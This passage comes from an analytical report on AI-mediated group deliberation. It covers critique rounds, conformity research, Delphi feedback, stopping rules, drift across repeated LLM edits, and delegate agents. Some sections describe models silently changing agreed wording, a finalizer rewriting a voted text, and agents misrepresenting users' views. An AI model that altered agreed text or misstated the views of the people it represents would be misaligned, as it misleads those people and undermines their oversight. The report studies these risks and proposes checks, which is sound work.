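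Tessler and colleagues could examine this with their existing data by comparing how far dissenters moved in groups where the revision gave them more weight and in groups where it did not. If dissenters moved because of concessions, those given more weight should have moved further towards the majority. If they moved because they felt outnumbered, the extra weight should have made little difference or made them move less.

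### What the critique round adds to the movement

None of these figures measures the effect of the critique round. Participants rated their positions only before the first of three questions and after the last, so an eight-point rise could have happened entirely before anyone wrote a critique.

The comparison with human mediators left out the critique phase. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found similar convergence in the rounds where the group preferred the human's statement. They take this as a sign that convergence may come from caucus mediation itself and not from anything special about the machine. It also suggests that groups can converge without a critique round. However, the analysis covers only rounds in which a human had written something the group particularly liked, and it cannot show whether a critique round would have increased or reduced the movement.

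A critique round could move dissenters towards the majority or help them hold their position. They look again at a text that four other people mostly like, and are reminded again that they are outnumbered. But they are also asked to put their objection in writing, and early research on conformity suggests that this may protect them from pressure to conform.

Solomon Asch ran the best-known of those experiments in the 1950s. He asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants gave that wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although people rarely made mistakes when they judged alone. When one other person answered correctly, participants conformed only about a quarter as often. Deutsch and Gerard later found that people who answered anonymously from separate booths still conformed, but less than people who sat face to face. Those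 who had first written down their own judgement conformed much less.

Members of a Habermas Machine group have two of these protections, because they answer privately and write their own opinion before they learn anyone else's. A critique strengthens the second. If it leads the model to write "two of us disagree", each dissenter may also learn that they have an ally. Someone in Ewan's position has no ally, and the phrase "one of us" confirms that he is alone. Asch's task also had an obviously correct answer, so we can't use his percentages to predict how often people will conform on public policy, where a person may have real doubts and others may have good arguments.

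### Seventy years of anonymous feedback

The Delphi method provides the longest record of people revising private judgements after learning what a group thinks. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for medical researchers, traces the method to Dalkey and Helmer at the Rand Corporation in the 1950s. Experts rate a list of items by questionnaire, the organisers send them an anonymous summary of everyone's ratings, and the experts rate the items again. Panel members do not have to meet, and an intermediary controls what each learns about the others.

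Delphi studies differ from the Habermas Machine mainly in what the intermediary sends back. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* explains that this feedback can be numbers, written comments or both. Numbers dominate in practice. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of the field, finds that most studies rely on standardised items and that open comments play a smaller part. A typical Delphi expert therefore learns how many people disagree but not much about their reasons. Colin is given the reasons, but he has only a rough idea of how many people disagree.

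Seeing how many others hold a view seems to be enough to shift people's opinions. Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, analysed five studies in which 628 mental health experts judged whether various categories were relevant. Before the third round, the experts saw the percentage of the panel that had called each category relevant. When that figure was 75% or more, opinion moved further towards the group's view, and when it was lower, opinion tended to move away from it. The experts' personal and professional characteristics made no significant difference.

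In a group of five, a majority of four is 80% and a majority of three is 60%. If the same pattern held in small groups, a lone dissenter would feel drawn towards the majority but a pair of dissenters would not. But nobody assigned the percentages at random, and when 80% of experts endorse a category, the rest may come to see that it is relevant just by thinking again. Delphi organisers also often treat around 75% agreement as consensus, so experts who saw a lower figure may have assumed that the category was about to fail.

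Participants who see the group's answers often keep their own or move further away. *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* covers two online panels in which 55 participants saw group feedback and held a discussion between two rounds of rating. Of 1,846 pairs of answers, 28% moved towards the group's median, 19% moved away from it and 53% stayed the same. About four in ten of the changes therefore went against the group. The group's influence may not fully explain why more answers moved towards the median than away from it. Someone who starts at the top of a scale can only move down, so even random changes would bring extreme answers closer to the middle.

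Some people are easier to move than others. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* cites earlier research in which people with more expertise changed their answers less, and suggests that confidence may matter too. We would expect this if people use the group's answer as evidence, because those who know less have more reason to rely on it. An unsure dissenter may therefore give up a correct answer when a confident majority is wrong.

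In three Delphi surveys about cancer research, Fish and colleagues invited patients and health professionals to explain in their own words why they had moved a score across an important threshold. They identified "vicarious thinking" (considering a question from someone else's point of view) as a key reason. For example, a surgeon might raise the score of a side effect after seeing how much it matters to patients. This is closer to persuasion than to pressure, and a good group statement could encourage it. But people may not notice that they are conforming, and those who do may prefer to give a reason that sounds better.

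Researchers who use the method remain wary of it. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* warns that even on an anonymous panel, the majority's leaning can pressure members to agree and suppress legitimate dissent. *(Con)Figuring out influence*, a Delphi study of emergency departments, acknowledges that participants may have changed an answer because they assumed the majority "must be right", or because someone else had raised a more relevant issue. The researchers could not tell which reason applied, and ratings alone would not show it.

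### When dissenters leave

A group can also appear to converge because dissenters drop out. On a panel of 100 experts, 70 might support a proposal. If seven supporters and 15 opponents stop replying before the next round, support rises to 63 out of 78, or 81%. The proposal would then pass a 75% threshold without anyone changing their mind.

*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) cites reports of Delphi studies that lost more than 90% of their participants. Total losses do not show whether dissenters leave more often than other people. The protocol for *Core outcome research measures in anal cancer (CORMAC)* gives every participant a number so that the researchers can check this by comparing the first-round views of people who leave with those of people who stay.

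Dropping out is a smaller problem in a paid, hour-long session than in a survey that takes months. Tessler and colleagues also charted convergence using only the rounds in which all five members gave ratings both before and after, so if a dissenter left, the group would be left out of the chart rather than look unanimous. A real consultation lasting several weeks would need to do the same, or at least report how the people who left had voted.

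### Whether the mediator seems too objective

Participants may give a statement extra authority because a machine wrote it. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg make this point in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter published in *Science* in May 2025. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a short summary by MINT Research, they argue that participants' trust in the system may rest on a misunderstanding of its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the model. They call for research into how the appearance of objectivity affects the results.

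Cohen and Kugelberg point out that different voting procedures can produce very different collective choices from the same inputs. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, also quotes their remark that changing the model's parameters "would shift which statements are selected as most representative". In the voting-age group, for example, the Schulze method selected a statement in favour of votes at 16 at the next election, while a proportional veto selected one that required political education first. Dev might revise his view to match the statement if he believed that the machine had discovered what his group agreed on. He would have less reason to if he knew that another defensible rule would have chosen the text he ranked first.

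Research on Delphi offers some support for this worry. According to the report on the three feedback trials, Bardecki argued that people treat a summary of the group's answers as an anchor, and shift towards it more if they find it credible. People might find a statement from an apparently neutral machine very credible, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the machine's statements seemed more impartial than those by human mediators.

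Their 2026 paper raises a concern about algorithmic aversion, the tendency to distrust a computer's output even when it is better than a person's, but does not discuss the letter. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, describe a similar "AI penalty", in which people are less willing to take part in AI-run deliberation and expect it to be of lower quality. Both effects could occur in the same consultation. Sceptics might stay away, leaving a group that trusts the AI more than most of the public does.

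Participants converged in rounds that a human mediator won, which suggests that people can move towards a statement without thinking it came from a machine, unless they mistook the human's statement for the machine's. Researchers could easily run a direct test by giving similar groups the same statements, telling some groups only that an AI had found their common ground, and showing others which statement a different voting rule would have chosen. If the groups shown the alternative moved less towards the statement, Cohen and Kugelberg would have been right to worry.

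### What privacy can and cannot prevent

There is a good case that private critiques reduce pressure. Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that people who never interact directly need not try to look good in front of the group, and that the group need not even know who holds which view. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular viewpoint.

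Those answers are reassuring about pressure that people notice and resent, but less informative about someone who assumes that four other people must know better, because that person may feel well informed rather than pressured. The critique in Communications of the ACM adds that the researchers did not measure how participants' attitudes towards one another changed. Such a measure would have helped distinguish persuasion from giving in, because a dissenter persuaded by the other side's reasons should understand those reasons better, whereas one who merely gave in may not.

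Privacy can also disadvantage dissenters because they cannot reply to the others directly. In a face-to-face discussion, Ewan could answer Amina, and she might concede a point. In caucus mediation, he can influence the others only through the model's account of his objection, while he reads the majority's case in a finished text that the group has voted for.

Researchers could test the effect of the critique round by randomly assigning groups after the first vote. Half would write critiques and receive a revision as usual. The other half would spend the same time explaining their ratings of the initial statement, which the model would not revise. Everyone would rate their position at the start, after the first vote and at the end, and again in a private survey a month later. Within each half, some groups would see statements with phrases such as "most of us" and others would see the same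 arguments without them. If dissenters moved further towards the majority only when they saw these phrases, the extra movement would be due to majority pressure, and the later survey would show how much of it lasted. The three main cohorts contained roughly 1,100 cases of a dissenter discussing a question, so an experiment of similar size could compare several hundred such cases in each half.

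## What happens over repeated rounds and who checks the last draft

With one critique round, members can object to the initial statement but not to the revision made in response. A second round would let them criticise that revision too, but the model would then write another. The published Habermas Machine experiments had at most one critique round, so evidence about longer processes comes from other systems, most of which replace some or all of the people with language models.

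### When to stop

A process that can repeat needs a stopping rule, a condition that ends it and settles which text the group keeps. These are the main options:

| Rule | The process ends when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | The group has completed, say, three rounds | The last revision may contain new errors |
| Approval threshold | Enough members accept the current draft | The others may have a valid objection |
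| Unanimity | Every member accepts the current draft | One person can hold out, and the rest may lean on that person |
| No further improvement | A revision does no better than the draft before it | A better text may be several changes away |

A fixed number of rounds is easy to schedule, but the group stops whatever the state of the draft. Stopping at an approval threshold takes the draft into account, but in a small group it can deny another round to the people who most need it. If 80% approval is enough, a group of five can stop while one member still objects. Under that rule, the invented voting-age group would have stopped with the false claim about Ewan still in its statement.

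Unanimity would protect Ewan only if the organisers define acceptance carefully. He left his comment box empty, so if the process stopped when nobody objected, his silence would count as a yes. Requiring each member to accept the text explicitly avoids this, but the last holdout then knows that everyone else is waiting, which is a form of majority pressure.

If revision stops when the draft no longer improves, the stopping point depends on who judges improvement. The group's average rating may level off while one member's rating is still rising. If the model judges, it can end the process over the members' objections.

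### One more draft than critiques

Suppose Ewan does write his critique, and the group has this text after one round:

> Four of us would support votes at 16 if schools taught every pupil how politics works. One of us would not, because the law treats people as adults at 18.

In a second round, Amina, Ben and Carys point out that they would support the change with or without better teaching. The model revises again:

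> Three of us support votes at 16, and a fourth would if schools taught every pupil how politics works. One of us thinks sixteen-year-olds are too immature to vote.

The first sentence is now right about all four supporters. But Ewan never mentioned maturity. He argued that voting should go with the other rights of adulthood. If the group planned only two rounds, he can't correct the new error. A third round would let him, but the model would then write another text that nobody had criticised.

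With *k* critique rounds, the model writes *k* + 1 statements and the members criticise the first *k*. If each rewrite has a 10% chance of adding an error, there is a 10% chance that the last rewrite adds one that members have no round left to report, whether the group holds one round or ten.

A closing vote only partly solves this, because members can reject a draft but not correct it. Ewan's group could choose between its last two drafts, as Habermas Machine groups do. The other four would prefer the new draft because it describes them properly. Ewan could vote for the old one, but he could not explain why or get his sentence corrected.

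The group can avoid the problem by ending on a review that leads to no change, so that it publishes exactly the text it reviewed. It can do this by stopping when everyone approves the draft. It can also stop when a revision brings no improvement, provided that it discards the revision and keeps the earlier draft.

### A unanimous vote on a text that then changed

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) combined several stopping rules in a system that writes second opinions on difficult medical cases. One language model plays up to five specialists, such as a neurologist and a radiologist. Each specialist writes an opinion, and the model merges these into a shared report. The specialists then vote on the report, and any who vote no critique it and propose a change. A moderator, played by the same model, either revises the report or records that it needs no substantive change.

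The reviews end when every specialist accepts the report, when the moderator sees no need for a substantive change, when a revision exactly repeats an earlier report, or after five reviews. The researchers ran the procedure 3,040 times, with eight models, 190 cases and two report formats. All the specialists accepted the first report in 39.6% of runs and eventually accepted a report in 97.8%. The moderator ended another 25 runs after deciding that the remaining objections called for no substantive change.

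The other 41 runs, only 1.3% of the total, reached the limit of five reviews. In these, the moderator revised the report after the fifth review, and the system kept that revision without another vote. The same lack of a final vote left Ewan with a false sentence.

For all of them, a "finalizer" wrote the delivered text after the reviews were over, using the case, the specialists' opinions, the last report and the reviews. The specialists never voted on this text, so the 97.8% describes agreement on a working document. The finalizer was instructed to keep unresolved disagreement and may usually have kept what the specialists accepted, but the vote cannot confirm that it did. An organiser who asks a model to "tidy up" an agreed group statement before publishing it also risks publishing something the group did not agree to.

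Some specialists also rejected a revision after accepting the previous draft. In runs that continued to another review, 7.4% of those who had accepted the first report rejected the second. The share was 18.5% at the next review, then 29.7%, then 17.9%. Some may have switched because of their colleagues' criticisms, which the system showed them from the second review onwards, and the later figures come from the longest runs, which were also the most contentious. Even so, a specialist who accepts one draft may not accept the next.

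Reports that went through more reviews did not score higher. Another language model rated the final texts from 0 to 3, and the average was 2.53 after one review, 2.42 after two and 2.44 after three or more. These averages partly reflect differences between models, so they do not show that the extra reviews were useless. The highest-scoring model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually finished in one review, while two weaker models accounted for most of the longest runs. A fair test would stop some runs early at random and let others continue.

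People may also take longer to agree than the specialists did. After the first revision, 83% of the specialists who had voted no changed to yes. Five people with different values would probably be harder to satisfy, and some of them would stop reading carefully well before a fifth review.

### Five rounds with simulated lawmakers

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, ran a process much closer to the Habermas Machine's. A language model stood in for each of 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, drawing on that person's votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. The simulated members of each party then tried to agree on statements about 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026.

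Each simulated lawmaker first writes a position that matches how the real lawmaker voted in parliament and never changes. A mediator model then proposes four statements of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, each. Each lawmaker lists what every statement gets right, omits and distorts, and adds a one-sentence verdict on it.

The system converts the verdict into a rating from 1 to 5. It measures how close the verdict is in meaning to five reference sentences, which run from "It's very unlikely that I would agree with this" to "It's very likely that I would agree with this". If s_k is the similarity to sentence *k* and s_min is the lowest of the five similarities, the rating is

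r = Σ k · (s_k − s_min) / Σ (s_k − s_min)

For example, similarities of 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.68 give a rating of about 3.9. The mediator keeps the statement with the highest mean rating and uses the lawmakers' comments on it to write the next four statements. It stops after five rounds.

Fixed positions make the results easier to interpret in one respect. Simulated lawmakers don't give in from fatigue or change their minds, so a rise in their ratings must come from the text or from chance variation in the model's answers.

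Gudiño-Rosero sorted each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counted a faction as covered if its average rating was at least 3.75. After five rounds, the mediator's statements covered reliably more factions than the party's own press release on the same proposal in 47 of 62 comparisons. They did so on nine of ten proposals for The Centre, but on only three of seven for the Evangelical People's Party.

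These counts show that the process can end with a broadly representative text, but not that it needed five rounds. A first-round statement might have beaten the press release too, so the comparison does not show how much each round added or when the gains levelled off. Press releases are also easy to beat on this measure because parties write them to persuade voters and look united.

The selection rule offers little protection to the person the statements represent worst. Suppose one statement gets ratings of 4.5 from four lawmakers and 1.5 from the fifth, while another gets 3.8 from all five. The first has the higher mean, 3.9, so the mediator keeps it. The fifth lawmaker's complaints go into the next round, but the same thing can happen again. The mediator also doesn't compare its new choice with the one from the previous round, so the statement chosen in round five can be worse than the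 one chosen in round four.

Simulated members also can't show how people behave over five rounds, because they do not skim, leave boxes empty or decide that objecting is pointless. The real lawmakers never rated the statements, and the stand-ins were better substitutes for some lawmakers than for others. Gudiño-Rosero compared the stand-ins' ratings of press releases with ratings based on what the same lawmakers had said in parliament about the same proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for The Centre, so The Centre's nine successes out of ten may be weaker evidence than they seem.

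### How repeated edits undo earlier concessions

A later round can also weaken an improvement made in an earlier one. In the invented group on the retirement age, Priya's critique led to this sentence: "Some of us could accept a later rise with at least ten years' notice." Suppose that in a second round Jess asks the model to include her point about people who lose a job at 64. The model adds it, but while smoothing the paragraph it also changes Priya's condition to "with enough notice", which nobody requested. A government could then claim that two years was enough.

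Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of accidental change in work documents. They gave models pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging the files back into one. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference in content is an error. Each test ran ten of these pairs in a row, for 20 edits in total. The documents came from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and computer code.

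The scores below show how closely the document still matched the original, with 100 for a perfect match. The first three rows are the best of the 19 models in the study:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 29.6 to 18.8 | 14.7 |

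The middle entry for GPT-4o, an older model, shows the fall from the fourth edit to the tenth. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 suggests that newer models will probably lose even less than GPT-5.4. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while stronger ones mostly altered it. Alterations are harder to notice because the sentence is still there, as Priya's was.

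A group statement should lose less by accident than these documents, which ran to thousands of words, because it is only a paragraph long and damage grew with length. The Habermas Machine could also restore a lost condition from the members' original opinions. But it may drop concessions for reasons that the document tests do not cover. Other members may ask for a shorter text, or the simulated election may favour a draft without the condition. Even if each revision has only a 3% chance of dropping a given concession, about 14% of concessions will be gone after five revisions.

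Organisers cannot easily judge this risk from a short trial. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but after 20 they scored 48.3 and 64.1. When Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic set of tools for more targeted editing, the models lost an extra six points on average.

Comparing drafts with ordinary software is a more dependable safeguard, because it finds every changed word. The system could keep a list of the changes each member had won and alert that member whenever a later draft altered one. Priya would then see "ten years'" crossed out and "enough" in its place. The alert has to come before the last vote so that she can still object.

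### A final vote among peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which people checked the text at several points. The process ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel each held a separate cycle of dialogue, with around 100 participants in total. About 120 people from all three groups then took part in a joint cycle.

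In each cycle, participants answered questions anonymously online and voted on one another's answers. An algorithm picked out the answers with support across divides. One of its measures was the lowest level of agreement in any group:

a_min(s) = min over groups G of a(s, G)

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement *s*. If 97%, 95% and 84% of the three groups agree, the score is 84%, however many people each group contains. A GPT-4 model then condensed the selected answers into a short list of statements, keeping the participants' own words where it could.

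Language experts compared the statements with the original answers, and a panel with representatives from every side asked for changes until it considered the statements fair. Finally, all the participants rated and ranked them, with no model predicting or filling in their votes.

The joint cycle produced five demands to world leaders, each supported by at least 90% of every group. All three groups ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Support for five messages to people in the region ranged from at least 84% of every group for ending the occupation and the expansion of settlements to at least 96% for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination. Konya and colleagues published only the lowest of the three groups' figures for each statement, because they feared that someone might use the separate results to sow division.

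These levels of agreement are striking in the middle of a war, although the participants were all peacebuilders who had chosen to take part. Konya and colleagues also warn that bland statements get wide agreement more easily than specific ones. The case study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the model, the separate cycles or the expert reviews contributed.

Participants answered a new set of questions in each of the four cycles, rather than repeatedly critiquing and revising one text. Between cycles, a small group of Israelis and Palestinians discussed the results and prepared the next questions. In one of these meetings, some people worried that a ban on justifying the attack of 7 October would also prevent anyone from explaining why it had happened. The group decided that claiming the attack was morally right was unacceptable but analysing its causes was acceptable. Ordinary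 participants could only vote on the drafts, so someone who rejected the statement on settlements could not propose wording they might have accepted.

The representatives' review and the participants' vote complement each other. Representatives can repair a sentence but may overlook what matters to people they do not know well, and the vote shows whether those people accept the result. Konya and colleagues suggest that future participants could critique and refine drafts, as in the Habermas Machine, and consider a final vote essential if they do.

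Even in this process, the organisers added wording that the reported vote did not cover. They turned the five demands into a joint letter with a new opening and closing, including the line "Help us break the cycle of violence so the next generation may flourish." Few peacebuilders would object to that sentence, but in a more divided group an unapproved introduction could do real harm, and a vote on the whole letter would take only a minute.

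### When a delegate does the checking

People have limited time to review drafts, so some designers want to hand the work to AI representatives. *Habermolt* describes a public platform where each user has an agent that learns their views in an interview and stores them as notes. The agent can join deliberations while the user is away. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate statements, and may propose a new one if an important position seems to be missing. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement.

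The platform has no rounds and no automatic stopping rule. When an agent adds a statement, the system places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking and recalculates the winner. The statement keeps that middle position until those agents reconsider it. The person who opened a deliberation can close it. Until then, no draft is final and the winner can change, so anyone who quotes the winning statement should give the date.

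Users express disagreement by correcting their own agent's notes, opinion, ranking or proposed statement, rather than by writing critiques of the group's statement. Each week, the platform emails each user one of their agent's recent actions, chosen by a model that looks for likely misrepresentation. Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but many had probably never looked, and the figures don't distinguish between these groups.

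Some opinions may have needed correcting. Opinions that agents wrote on their own resembled one another more than those based on an interview about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". The interview-based average comes from only 33 opinions, but the pattern suggests that the model's habits were partly replacing the users' views.

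This makes a delegate's critique a weaker test of whether a draft represents the person. Ewan compares a draft with what he thinks, while his agent would compare it with its notes about what he thinks. If the notes wrongly record that he considers sixteen-year-olds immature, the agent will approve a sentence that says so and may object to a correct one. Its approval shows only that the draft matches the notes. Agents built on similar models may also miss the same errors, so unanimous approval from five of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

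If Ewan fixes the notes, his agent will represent him better in future, but its contributions to earlier deliberations will stay as they were unless he finds and changes each one. *Habermolt* points out that this burden grows with the agent's activity. The platform also cannot distinguish edits that correct the agent from edits that reflect a user's change of mind, and only corrections are evidence of misrepresentation.

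A direct test would be to have users criticise a sample of statements without seeing their agents' comments, and then count how many of the users' objections the agents had also raised. Until agents do well on such a test, they are better suited to drawing a user's attention to a draft than to approving it. For example, an agent could compare every revision with Ewan's original opinion and send him the one sentence about him that had changed, so that he could reply within seconds that he had never mentioned maturity.
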